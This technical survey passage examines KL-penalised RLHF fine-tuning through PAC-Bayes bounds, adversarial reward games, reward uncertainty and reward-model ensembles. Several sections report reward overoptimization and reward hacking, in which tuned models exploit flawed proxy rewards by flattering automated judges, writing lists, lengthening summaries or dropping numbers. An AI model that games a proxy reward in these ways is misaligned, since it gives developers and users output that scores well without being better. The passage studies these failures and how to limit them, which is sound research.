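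For a given λ, the only terms on the right side of the bound that depend on Q are E_Q[L̂] + KL(Q, P)/λ. This sum is the negative of the fine-tuning objective, with −L̂ as the reward and 1/λ as β. The Q that minimizes the bound is therefore the Gibbs posterior, proportional to P(h) exp(−λL̂(h)).

For a reward between 0 and 1, the bound limits how far the true average can fall below the measured one. Take 10,000 samples, a KL divergence of 10 nats and 95% confidence. Then log(1/ε) ≈ 3.0, the best λ is √(8n × 13.0) ≈ 1,020, and the gap is √(13.0/20,000) ≈ 0.025. Other choices give different gaps:

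| Case | Gap |
|---|---|
| Catoni's bound, best λ | 0.025 |
| λ ten times too large or too small | 0.129 |
| λ picked afterwards from 100 preset values that include the best | 0.030 |
| McAllester's bound, no λ to choose | 0.047 |
| Best λ, KL of 100 nats | 0.072 |
| Best λ, 40,000 samples | 0.013 |

The best λ depends on the KL divergence, which is usually unknown until training ends, so reaching 0.025 requires a lucky or well-informed choice. The third row shows that choosing λ from a preset list gives a result only slightly worse.

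If a developer repeated the whole procedure many times with new samples, the expected reward on new data would be no more than 0.025 below the measured reward in at least 95% of the repetitions. This bound applies to the average over new cases and over predictors drawn from Q, so a system that fails disastrously on one prompt in a hundred could still satisfy it.

The bound holds even if the prior P favours terrible predictors, but a good Q is then far from P and the bound is loose. Alquier's example is a network with about a million weights, each either +1 or −1, trained on 10,000 images. With a uniform prior, the bound on the error rate is greater than one, so it is uninformative. Since the guarantee does not depend on anyone believing P, it gives no reason to treat P as a belief. Bissiri and colleagues likewise hold that minimizing such a bound does not by itself justify a belief update.

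The bound also takes the scores as given. If an automated judge rewards flattery, the bound guarantees that flattery will score almost as well on new prompts as it did in the 10,000 samples.

### Weights and outputs

In PAC-Bayes theory, Q and P are usually distributions over network weights, whereas fine-tuning's KL penalty compares the distributions over answers of two networks with fixed weights. These two divergences can be very different. Reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but none of its answers, so the divergence over answers is zero. A single fine-tuned network puts all its probability on one setting of the weights, so its divergence from any smooth distribution over weights is infinite, even if its distribution over answers is only 10 nats from the reference model's.

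The bound applies directly to fine-tuning's penalty in one artificial case, where 10,000 raters independently score every possible answer to a single prompt. The answers are the "predictors", π0 is the prior, π is the posterior, and the gap of 0.025 applies to a new rater's scores for the model's answers. With many prompts, a predictor must be a list of answers, one per prompt, and the divergences add up across prompts. At 10 nats each, 10,000 prompts come to 100,000 nats. With one score per prompt, the bound on the gap is about 2.2, which is useless for a reward that cannot exceed 1.

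*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) presents the first informative bounds for billion-parameter models trained this way. Its prior assigns higher probability to weight changes with shorter descriptions, so the size of the compressed change in bits replaces the KL term. The change must compress to very few bytes for the bound to be tight. With 10,000 prompts and 95% confidence, a 100-byte change gives a bound of about 0.17 on the generalization gap, even with unlimited sampled answers per prompt.

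They therefore trained a large teacher by ordinary reinforcement learning, then trained a student to imitate it using a method that can reduce the weight change to a single adjustable number. The students kept 84–97% of the teachers' performance and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the fine-tuned models' measured accuracy and 9–51% above the base model's. The bound depends on the final weights and their measured accuracy, not on how the weights were trained, so it would also hold for a model trained with no KL penalty.

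### Sampling error and reward shift

Correct answers to mathematics problems are close to what the developer wants, but a reward learned from human preferences is a proxy, so a guarantee also has to cover the difference between it and the true reward. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the total error in the training objective J, meaning the difference between its measured value under the proxy and its actual value under the true reward.

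These results assume that both rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the reward model has a finite mean squared error on its training data. That data must include, at least occasionally, every kind of answer the tuned model gives, and the tuned model must not give kinds that are rare in the data too often. Finally, the log ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to the reference model's must have a finite average absolute value. In practice, developers often clip this log ratio to between −τ and τ because a few extreme values can destabilize training.

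For a model chosen in advance, n prompts and K sampled answers to each, the error is, with probability at least 1 − ε, no more than

(1 + 2βτ) [√(log(4/ε)/(2n)) + √(log(4/ε)/(2nK))] + C·e + β·c.

The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. The second, C·e, is reward shift, where e is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training data and C measures how far the tuned model's answers have moved from that data. The third is the effect of clipping, where c is the average amount clipping removes from the log ratio. Raising τ reduces the clipping error but increases the sampling error.

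C is the root mean square, over the reward model's training data, of the ratio between an answer's probability under the tuned model and its probability in that data. If the data came from the reference model in the three-answer example, C is about 1.6 at β = 1, 5.9 at β = 0.5 and 9.9 at β = 0.25. With e = 0.05, the reward-shift term rises from 0.08 to 0.29 and then 0.49. Extra prompts or sampled answers would not reduce this term, but a better reward model would, as would preference data closer to the tuned model's own answers. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually cannot observe e, because pairwise preferences do not reveal the true reward. Developers can therefore use the bound to identify sources of error, but can rarely calculate a reliable value for it.

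When the developer chooses the model after seeing the data, Tang and colleagues replace log(4/ε) with KL(Q, P) + log(8/ε), where Q and P are distributions over weights. This KL divergence appears only in the sampling error. The KL divergence in the fine-tuning objective J compares distributions over answers, and a low value does not by itself guarantee a small coefficient C. In the example, fine-tuning raises the probability of answer C from 0.01 to 0.119 with a total KL divergence of only 0.30 nats, but that answer accounts for more than half of the squared coefficient.

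PAC-Bayes theory therefore supports neither reading. It derives the tilted distribution by minimizing an upper bound that holds whether or not the prior is anyone's belief. The bound holds "for every Q at once", including a Q that an opponent picks after seeing the samples, but this doesn't support the worst-case reading because the opponent chooses the predictor while the reward stays fixed. Protection against a wrong reward requires a bound in which the reward can vary.

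## The case for reading the penalty as protection against an adversary

An identity from convex analysis equates the KL penalty with the worst damage that an imagined opponent, the implicit adversary, could do by altering the reward. On the worst-case reading, a developer accepts the penalty in exchange for a bound on the damage that errors in the reward can do.

### From risk-sensitive control to model misspecification

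The idea has roots in control theory. A risk-averse controller values an uncertain payoff at less than its average. If the payoff r depends on a draw from π0, a common formula for this lower value is −β log E_π0[exp(−r/β)], which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Putting −r into the Gibbs variational identity shows that

−β log E_π0[exp(−r/β)] = min over q of { E_q[r] + β KL(q, π0) }.

The right-hand side describes an opponent who replaces the probabilities π0 with less favourable ones, q, and incurs a penalty of β per nat of divergence. Risk aversion is therefore equivalent to fearing that one's probabilities are wrong. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, note that Hansen and Sargent adopted robust control methods to deal with economic models that may be misspecified. In Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences, q is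 an alternative model that is hard to distinguish from the decision-maker's own.

Hansen and Sargent's opponent chooses the probabilities and incurs the KL penalty, whereas in fine-tuning the developer does both. The signs also differ. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the reference model's answers have an average reward of 0.32 and a risk-averse value of 0.21, but the training objective's optimum is the risk-seeking value, 0.52. Ortega and Lee associate this sign with a cooperative environment and the opposite sign with an adversarial one. The older work therefore does not show that fine-tuning is cautious. An adversary in fine-tuning cannot choose the probabilities, so it has to alter the reward.

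### Rewriting the penalty as a game

Let Δ(y) be the amount that the adversary takes off the reward of answer y, so that the altered reward is r' = r − Δ. A negative Δ raises the reward. For its changes, the adversary pays a fine of

β (E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] − 1),

which is zero if it changes nothing and grows exponentially with the size of a cut. Against a model π, it gains the average cut, E_π[Δ], and loses the fine. It can deal with each answer separately by maximizing

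π(y) Δ(y) − β π0(y) exp(Δ(y)/β).

The derivative with respect to Δ(y) is zero when π(y) = π0(y) exp(Δ(y)/β), so the best cut is

Δ(y) = β log [π(y) / π0(y)].

The adversary cuts the reward of every answer that training has made more probable and raises the reward of every answer that training has made less probable. The average cut is then β KL(π, π0). The fine is zero, because π0 exp(Δ/β) equals π and so adds up to one. Hence

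β KL(π, π0) = max over Δ of { E_π[Δ] − β (E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] − 1) }.

Subtracting both sides from E_π[r] turns the maximum into a minimum:

J(π) = min over Δ of { E_π[r − Δ] + β (E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] − 1) }.

Training maximizes J, so it solves a max-min problem in which the model sets its probabilities first and the adversary then responds. Ortega and Lee derive this game. Their fine differs from the one above only by constants, and their β is the inverse of the penalty strength. They apply the same method to other penalties. With no penalty, the adversary cannot change anything. A quadratic penalty gives the adversary implicit in modern portfolio theory, where investors spread their money to reduce risk.

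### The robust set and its guarantee

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, replace the fine with a limit. The adversary's best move incurs no fine, and they prove that forbidding every move that would incur one leaves the minimum unchanged. In this text's notation, the adversary may then choose any reward r' for which

E_π0[exp((r − r')/β)] ≤ 1.

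These rewards form the robust set. For every r' in it and every model π,

E_π[r'] ≥ E_π[r] − β KL(π, π0) = J(π).

The expected altered reward is never less than the value of the penalized objective. By the Gibbs identity, E_π[Δ] − β KL(π, π0) is at most β log E_π0[exp(Δ/β)], which is zero or less for every Δ in the set. The average cut, E_π[Δ], therefore can't exceed the penalty, β KL(π, π0).

Unlike a PAC-Bayes bound, this guarantee has no probability of failure. The set depends only on r, π0 and β, so a developer could write it down before training. Among all models, π* has the highest guaranteed value, which is β log Z.

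The adversary can make larger cuts to the rewards of answers that the reference model rarely gives. The cut to the reward of answer y must stay below β log(1/π0(y)), and it can approach that limit only if the rewards of the other answers rise without bound. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the limits are 0.36 for A, 1.24 for B and 4.61 for C.

### Indifference and hedging

Against π* at β = 1, the adversary's most damaging reductions are −0.524 for A, 0.476 for B and 2.476 for C. They raise A's reward from 0 and lower B's from 1 and C's from 3, so all three rewards become 0.524. This is the balance condition from the derivation of π*, where each answer's reward minus its share of the penalty was the same. Here that difference is interpreted as the reward after the adversary has changed it.

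Ortega and Lee call this property indifference. It is characteristic of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If one answer were worth more than the others after the adversary's move, the model could gain by giving it more probability, but it can't gain this way when all the answers are worth the same.

The model should randomize because the adversary responds to its probabilities. Indifference alone does not explain this, since a model that always answered C would also earn 0.524 against these particular altered rewards. But against that model, the adversary could raise the rewards of A and B as far as it liked, because the model never gives those answers, and this would let the adversary cut C's reward by nearly 4.61. Against π*, raising A's reward also raises the model's expected reward, because the model gives A 41% of the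 time. The table compares several models over the robust set for β = 1.

| Model | Average proxy reward | Guaranteed average over the set |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | −0.36 |
| Always B | 1 | −0.24 |
| Always C | 3 | −1.61 |
| Reference model | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| π* for β = 0.5 | 2.07 | −0.14 |
| π* for β = 1 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

Spreading probability over several answers is thus a hedge, but the right amount of spread depends on the set of rewards the adversary can choose from. Training twice at β = 1 with the same reward produces the same model as training once at β = 0.5, so the second round lowers the guarantee over the original set from 0.52 to −0.14.

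The same pattern appears in tasks with many steps. Brekelmans and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world where it earned 5 for reaching a pill and lost 1 for stepping in water. In the square next to the pill, the worst-case changes cut the reward for moving to the pill and raised the reward for moving towards the water. Stronger penalties protected the agent against larger cuts but lowered the value of the objective.

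### Other penalties and other adversaries

Three papers from 2021 extend the argument beyond a KL penalty on single decisions. In the most general, *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) cover any concave objective, including those used to imitate an expert. They prove that the policy found by regularized training is optimal for the adversary's worst-case reward. They consider this striking because it connects a regularized policy to ordinary reward maximization. For a language model that gives a single answer, though, the worst-case reward is the same for every answer, so every model is optimal for it and the result is not very informative.

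Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, study an entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for acting unpredictably. Their main addition is a proof for the case where an adversary may alter the environment within limits. In that case, training on the logarithm of the reward, plus the entropy bonus and a term for how unpredictable the environment is, maximizes a lower bound on the original reward.

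Eysenbach and Levine tested this on simulated robots. In one task, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search procedure moved the hole to the worst position within a given distance. When the hole moved slightly, agents trained with and without the bonus both succeeded nearly every time. When it moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the agent with the bonus still succeeded, and beyond that neither did. The agent without the bonus always took the same route to the hole, while the other had learned many routes. Eysenbach and Levine stress that the protection appears only with a fairly large bonus.

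*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) instead starts from the reward errors that a developer wants protection against and derives the penalty from them. If the squared reward errors sum to at most α², the matching penalty is α times the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. In the three-answer example with α = 1, the best model under this penalty always answers C, because C is still worth at least 2 and no other answer can be worth more than that. Under the KL penalty at β = 1, the best model answers C only 12% of the time. The developer's assumptions about the errors can therefore greatly change which model is best.

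Derman and colleagues' method also saves computation. On a grid of 25 squares, they evaluated a policy against the worst case in 0.02 seconds with a penalty, compared with 54.8 seconds when they solved the adversary's problem explicitly. Statisticians already knew that penalties and robustness are linked, but Derman and colleagues knew of only four other works that made the connection in reinforcement learning when they expanded their paper into *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

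For the KL penalty, Derman and colleagues give a different set from the one above. It requires every altered reward to be at least r(y) − β log[π(y)/π0(y)], so the set depends on the model. For π* in the example, every answer must have a reward of at least 0.524. This excludes the proxy reward, which gives A a reward of 0. The set from Brekelmans and colleagues is larger and always contains the proxy reward. Both sets have the same worst case and therefore lead to the same objective, so the objective alone does not determine which errors a model is protected against.

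Brekelmans and colleagues also correct two conclusions about entropy. In Eysenbach and Levine's version, the sum of exp(Δ/β) over all actions must be at most 1, with no reference probabilities. Leaving the rewards unchanged breaks this limit because every term is then 1. Each term must be below 1, so the adversary can only raise rewards, and protection against higher rewards is of little use. Eysenbach and Levine also found, to their surprise, that a larger entropy bonus made the policy less robust.

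Both results come from a missing constant. With N actions, an entropy bonus equals a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution plus β log N. The constant does not change which policy is best, but it shifts all the altered rewards. When the uniform distribution is included as the reference, the set contains the original reward and grows as the penalty gets stronger. With two equally likely actions, for example, the adversary cannot cut either reward by 1 at β = 1, however much it raises the other. At β = 2 it can, if it raises the other by at least 2.09.

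### Which reward errors the set leaves out

A developer who wants protection against a faulty reward needs the true reward to be in the robust set. But the set depends on π0 and β, not on how anyone obtained the reward. Two reward models that gave the same scores would have identical robust sets, even if one was fitted to 500 human comparisons and the other to 50,000.

Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that an agent can express uncertainty about its reward through the strength of the penalty, and they mention learning from human preferences as an application. This gives β a meaning in units of reward, which the Bayesian reading could not do for a learned score. A developer who fears that the proxy overrates a one-in-a-hundred answer by 2 points needs β above 0.43 for the set to contain that error. The shape of the set also suits a reward model whose scores are least reliable for answers that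 the reference model seldom gives. However, a rare answer can still have a reliable score, as when a program has checked an unusual proof. A developer who knows which scores are doubtful would do better to let an adversary vary the reward within that uncertainty, which leads to a different objective.

A more serious problem follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials:

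exp(E_π0[r − r']/β) ≤ E_π0[exp((r − r')/β)] ≤ 1.

The average of r − r' under π0 therefore cannot be positive, so no error in the set makes the proxy overstate the reward on average over the reference model's own answers. If the proxy overrates some answers, it must underrate others by enough to compensate.

Developers often fear the opposite case, a reward that is accurate for ordinary answers but far too high for a few odd ones. Suppose the rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B in the example are correct, but C's true reward is −1 instead of 3. The average in the definition of the set is then 0.99 + 0.01 × exp(4) ≈ 1.54, so the true reward lies outside the set. It would be inside only if A's true reward were at least 1.45.

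Adding a constant to a reward does not change which answers are better. Any altered reward r' can therefore be brought into the set by adding β log E_π0[exp((r − r')/β)], and subtracting the same constant from the guarantee gives a bound for the original r'. In this case the constant is 0.43, so the guarantee for π* falls from 0.52 to 0.10, which is a weak bound. The actual average true reward is 0.35 for π* and 0.28 for the reference model, so training did help, but the developer could not have learned this from a guarantee of 0.10. With heavy-tailed errors the constant can be infinite, and then there is no guarantee.

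Even inside the set, π* is guaranteed a minimum average reward but not an improvement over the reference model. If the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, the average in the definition is about 0.59, so they belong to the set. π* then earns 1.30 on average, well above the guaranteed 0.52 but below the reference model's 1.69, so the developer would have done better not to train.

Experiments with altered rewards give limited support for the guarantee. Eysenbach and Levine tested agents on four simulated control tasks under the worst-case reward, and only the agents trained with an entropy bonus did well. But the worst-case reward is the original reward minus the logarithm of the policy's probability for the action, and those agents were trained to maximize its average. The result shows that the training worked, which is a much weaker finding than showing that the agents are protected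 against realistic errors.

Husain and colleagues ran a more independent test. They trained agents to swing up a pendulum with a faulty reward, which added about 5 points whenever the true reward was −5 or lower, and then measured the true reward. A moderate entropy bonus gave better results than none, but too large a bonus made them worse. They found the same pattern for a simulated running robot. However, these alterations only raised the reward, so by Jensen's inequality the true reward was outside the robust set for a uniform reference, and the guarantee cannot explain why the bonus helped. Husain and colleagues mention that regularization can also make training more stable, which might account for some of the benefit.

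### An adversary for every model

The worst-case reading shares a weakness with the Bayesian one. The formula β log[π(y)/π0(y)] gives a reward that makes any model with the same possible answers as the reference model a "posterior". The same formula gives an adversary for any such model. For the earlier model with probabilities of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, the worst cuts at β = 1 are about −1.95, −1.06 and 4.38. Brekelmans and colleagues accept that any such policy can have an adversarial interpretation, and that the same policy has different adversaries under different penalties. Ortega and Lee likewise grant that someone can construct an objective that makes any given policy optimal.

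However, their framework does rank the models. With the original rewards, the guarantee for this model is −0.70, worse than the reference model's 0.32. The indifference condition also fails, since the altered rewards are unequal (1.95, 2.06 and −1.38). Brekelmans and colleagues use this condition as a test in their grid world, where equal altered rewards confirm that training has reached the optimum. The test checks only whether a model maximizes J.

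Eysenbach and Levine reply more constructively by proving that, for any collection of possible rewards, entropy-regularized training on some single reward gives the best worst-case policy. Their proof uses the logarithm of that policy's probabilities as the reward, so finding the reward this way requires already knowing the policy. They therefore tested a practical version, which looks for a reward whose robust set contains all the candidates. On ten small problems, each with five actions and five candidate rewards, it averaged 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for choosing actions at random and 56% for optimizing the lowest candidate reward for each action. They add that a larger robust set is not always better, because a policy that must be robust to everything may have to do nothing. The practical version needs a list of candidate rewards to protect against,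 which a developer who sets only π0 and β has not supplied.

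## How each reading treats an uncertain reward

So far each answer has had one fixed reward, and both readings have led to the same tilted distribution. In practice a developer may have only a range of plausible rewards for an answer, with mean μ and variance σ². The training objective accepts one number per answer, so the developer must reduce the range to a single effective reward. The two readings lead to different effective rewards. Control as inference puts the reward of an uncertain answer above μ, while the worst-case reading puts it below μ because it assumes an adversary who exploits the uncertainty.

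### Three effective rewards

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both rules. The optimistic one comes from control as inference, where an answer with reward r is optimal (O = 1) with probability exp(r/β), once the rewards are shifted to be at most zero. If r is uncertain, the probability that answer y is optimal is the average of this exponential over the plausible rewards:

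p(O = 1 | y) = E[exp(r/β)].

Bayes' rule multiplies π0(y) by this average. A known reward R would multiply it by exp(R/β), so the effective reward is

R_opt = β log E[exp(r/β)].

By Jensen's inequality, the effective reward is never below μ. If the plausible rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, the average of exp(r/β) is exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)) and the effective reward is μ + σ²/(2β). A Gaussian has no upper limit, so exp(r/β) can exceed 1 and is no longer strictly a probability, but the formula still works.

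The pessimistic rule applies the risk-averse formula from control theory to p, the developer's distribution for the reward, which an adversary replaces with a less favourable q:

R_rob = min over q of { E_q[r] + β KL(q, p) } = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

If p is Gaussian, the adversary does best by shifting the whole distribution down by some distance d, which incurs a penalty of βd²/(2σ²). The sum μ − d + βd²/(2σ²) is smallest at d = σ²/β, which gives an effective reward of μ − σ²/(2β). The two effective rewards are symmetric about μ only when p is symmetric. A long upper tail, for example, adds a term that raises both.

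Ordinary expected utility gives a third, neutral rule. A decision-maker who is unsure of the reward averages the objective J over the plausible rewards. Because J is linear in the reward, this average depends on the reward distribution only through its mean, μ. Similarly, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) prove in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when users in a population value an answer differently, only the mean of their rewards affects a model's expected value.

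Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and both have a mean reward of 1. The first answer's reward is known exactly, and the second's has a variance of 4. The second answer's share of the tilted distribution depends heavily on the rule for handling uncertain rewards.

| Rule | Effective reward at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
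| Optimistic | 3 | 62% | 88% | 99.97% |
| Neutral | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pessimistic | −1 | 38% | 12% | 0.03% |

The odds of the uncertain answer against the known one are exp(σ²/(2β²)) under the optimistic rule and exp(−σ²/(2β²)) under the pessimistic rule, so halving β multiplies the exponent by four. At β = 0.5, the optimistic and pessimistic rewards differ by 8 points, although both rules use the same mean of 1.

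### Two rules called Bayesian

The optimistic and neutral rules can both be called Bayesian, since each averages over a probability distribution for the unknown reward. The optimistic rule averages the exponential of the reward, and the neutral rule averages the reward itself. Control as inference assumes that the answer was optimal and infers which answer it probably was. An answer with a wide range of plausible rewards has a better chance of an extremely high one, which makes it more probable under that assumption.

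But the same conditioning on success also changes beliefs about the reward. At β = 1, the expected reward of the uncertain answer rises from 1 to 5, although nobody has observed a success or learned anything new about the answer. Levine corrected the same optimism about chance events, which an agent cannot influence. A model likewise cannot influence the true reward of its answer. Applying the same correction here, by holding the beliefs about the reward fixed, gives the neutral rule. The neutral rule therefore better deserves the name when a developer trains once against a fixed set of beliefs.

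The neutral rule also accounts for unreliable scores, because μ depends on how reliable they are. Suppose true rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and an answer receives a score of 3. If the scorer's errors have a variance of 0.25, the expected true reward is 2.4. If they have a variance of 4, it is only 0.6. A Bayesian applies this discount without any pessimism. If a developer skips it and uses the raw score as μ, a penalty for uncertainty may help simply by lowering a mean that was too high. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) applies a related idea during training. It separates signal from noise in the scores for a prompt and gives unreliable scores less weight in the update, instead of subtracting a penalty from them.

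Optimism makes sense when the developer can collect more feedback. In the two-answer example, the developer can try the uncertain answer once, learn its reward and then keep the better answer. The expected reward after that trial is about 1.80 per turn, compared with 1 if the developer never tries the uncertain answer. K-learning uses the optimistic rule for this reason.

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, study training in rounds, where people rate the latest model's answers and those ratings train the next reward model. Earlier methods added optimism by giving the reward model a bonus for raising β log Z, the best achievable value of the objective. Li and colleagues prove that under a KL penalty this bonus has no effect on the resulting policies, because adding a constant to every reward raises β log Z without changing the predicted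 preferences or π*. Their replacement bonus favours answers that the reference model seldom gives, and training with it generally did better than the same training without a bonus. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, also use optimistic bonuses, and their proof covers reward models too simple to represent the true reward.

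### A second adversary

The KL penalty does not give a developer the pessimistic reward. The implicit adversary cuts each answer's reward by β log[π(y)/π0(y)], which contains no σ². In the two-answer example with mean rewards, the best model keeps the reference model's even split, so this adversary cuts neither the known answer's reward nor the uncertain one's. The fall from 50% to 12% comes entirely from a second adversary, who knows the developer's distribution for each reward.

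Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two KL terms have distinct roles but give them the same coefficient, β, for simplicity. A larger β lets the implicit adversary make larger cuts but penalizes the second adversary more for departing from p, so it increases protection against the first and reduces protection against the second. With a separate coefficient γ for the second adversary, the effective reward is μ − σ²/(2γ), and at β = 1 and γ = 4 the uncertain answer's share is 38% instead of 12%. Neither reading determines γ, which has to come from a judgement about how far p can be trusted.

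*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) combines both adversaries in one objective, which gives each answer the lowest of several estimated rewards and then applies the usual KL penalty.

### Measuring uncertainty with an ensemble

Any of these rules needs a distribution for the reward, but an ordinary reward model supplies only a score. The usual remedy is to train several reward models for the same task with different random seeds and use the disagreement within this ensemble to measure uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Hahami and colleagues later showed that the pessimistic formula approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks, and that for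 a Gaussian it equals the variance-penalized mean with λ = 1/(2β).

The variance penalty can be inaccurate when the scores are far from Gaussian. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 3 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 2.2 and the variance is 2.56. At β = 1, the exact pessimistic reward is 0.54 and the Gaussian formula gives 0.92. At β = 0.25, the exact value is −0.60, but the Gaussian formula gives −2.92, far below any member's score. Hahami and colleagues, whose paper is purely theoretical, still recommend the Gaussian formula as a default because a small ensemble gives little information about the shape of the distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%.

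Coste and colleagues tested for reward overoptimization, in which proxy reward rises while true reward falls. They used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and ensembles of five reward models. A larger reward model, which they called the gold model, labelled the training comparisons in place of people, and they used its scores as the true reward when judging the results. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters.

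The experiments with best-of-n sampling drew up to 12,500 answers and kept the one with the highest score. In these experiments, the ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimizing the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimization, but optimizing its lowest score or applying a variance penalty did not. In PPO training, these two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be twenty times as strong, and performance suffered. Pessimism about rewards and the KL penalty thus served different functions, as expected from the two-adversary account.

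Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using comparisons and labels from people. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, with different random seeds, and fine-tuned each copy five times. The 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate on familiar data. Yet, for both summaries and dialogue, two reward models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different answers out of 16 more than half the time.

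In best-of-n sampling on summaries, an ensemble with different pretraining seeds won 90% of comparisons with the starting model, as judged by a larger reward model. An ensemble that differed only in fine-tuning won 87.3%, and a single reward model averaged 85.3%. The rule for combining scores mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. Taking the lowest score did worse overall, and the plain mean was usually at or near the top, though the pessimistic rules were slightly ahead for small reward models on summaries. Most of the gain therefore came from averaging out individual errors. This averaging is also justified under the neutral rule, because the ensemble mean is a better estimate of μ.

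No ensemble corrected the errors that its members shared. When trained for helpfulness, the model wrote lists in about half its answers, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Its summaries doubled in length. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models gave these habits high scores, so their disagreement was low where their errors were large. A penalty on σ² cannot help here, however large λ is. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Gleave and Irving that the estimated uncertainty of such ensembles was only weakly related to their actual error. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to all the members starting from the same language model.

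### Pessimism in place of the KL penalty

A KL penalty discourages unusual answers whether or not their scores are reliable. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, conclude that a developer with a pessimistic reward should drop the penalty. They start with an ordinary reward model and use it to select answers by best-of-n sampling. They then retrain it to lower the scores of the selected answers relative to answers from a reference model, while still requiring it to predict the human comparisons. An answer keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it. This method takes the worst case over whole reward functions, so the developer doesn't have to estimate σ² for each answer.

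On summaries of Reddit posts, the retrained reward raised the win rate of best-of-n sampling against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also trained a model with PPO on this reward and no KL penalty. The model moved far from the original data, but its summaries were generally at least as good as those from established methods that keep a penalty. Distance from the reference model is therefore a poor measure of harm once the reward no longer overrates unfamiliar answers.

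In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) similarly criticize limits on the whole distribution, and subtract a separate penalty from each answer's score. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the language model. When the network predicts an answer's features badly, the answer is probably atypical, and they lower its score. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a related penalty for reward that depends on features the starting model's answers barely cover.

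Yu and colleagues trained the network on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the system chose one of 512 answers.

| Chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
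| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty clearly helped, but a system that ignored the reward and picked the most typical answer (last row) did nearly as well on GSM8K and better on the other two benchmarks. On BigBench-Hard, the reward was actively misleading. The experiment is good evidence that typical answers are safer than answers chosen by a bad reward model, but much weaker evidence for a lower bound on the reward as such. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, a long, wrong answer without the required final line fell from first place to 996th out of 1,000.

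Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a stronger KL penalty early on could make later training worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, then trained each version further against the mean score of three reward models. Their measure of damage, the accumulated excess of proxy over true performance, was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 respectively. The evidence is thin because three values fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, the later training also used a KL penalty that depended on β, and the loss of variety that was meant to explain the effect hardly appeared. They also varied the KL penalty without testing pessimism about the reward.

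### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

"Worst-case" also covers several rules. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model for the worst distribution within a set around the estimated one, but methods differ in what the distribution describes. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) varies the mix of text spans in the training data, but not the reward. The method improved most results on unfamiliar mathematics and programming problems for two 8-billion-parameter models, but it offers no guarantee against worst-case safety failures.

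Wang and colleagues do vary the reward. For each prompt, their adversary may change the rewards of all the answers by a total of δ. To minimize the model's expected reward, it spends the whole budget on the model's most probable answer, so standard DRO maximizes

E_π[r] − δ max over y of π(y).

This penalty favours an even spread regardless of which answers the proxy ranks highest. Wang and colleagues instead minimize the worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between the model's score under the altered reward and the score of the best model for that reward.

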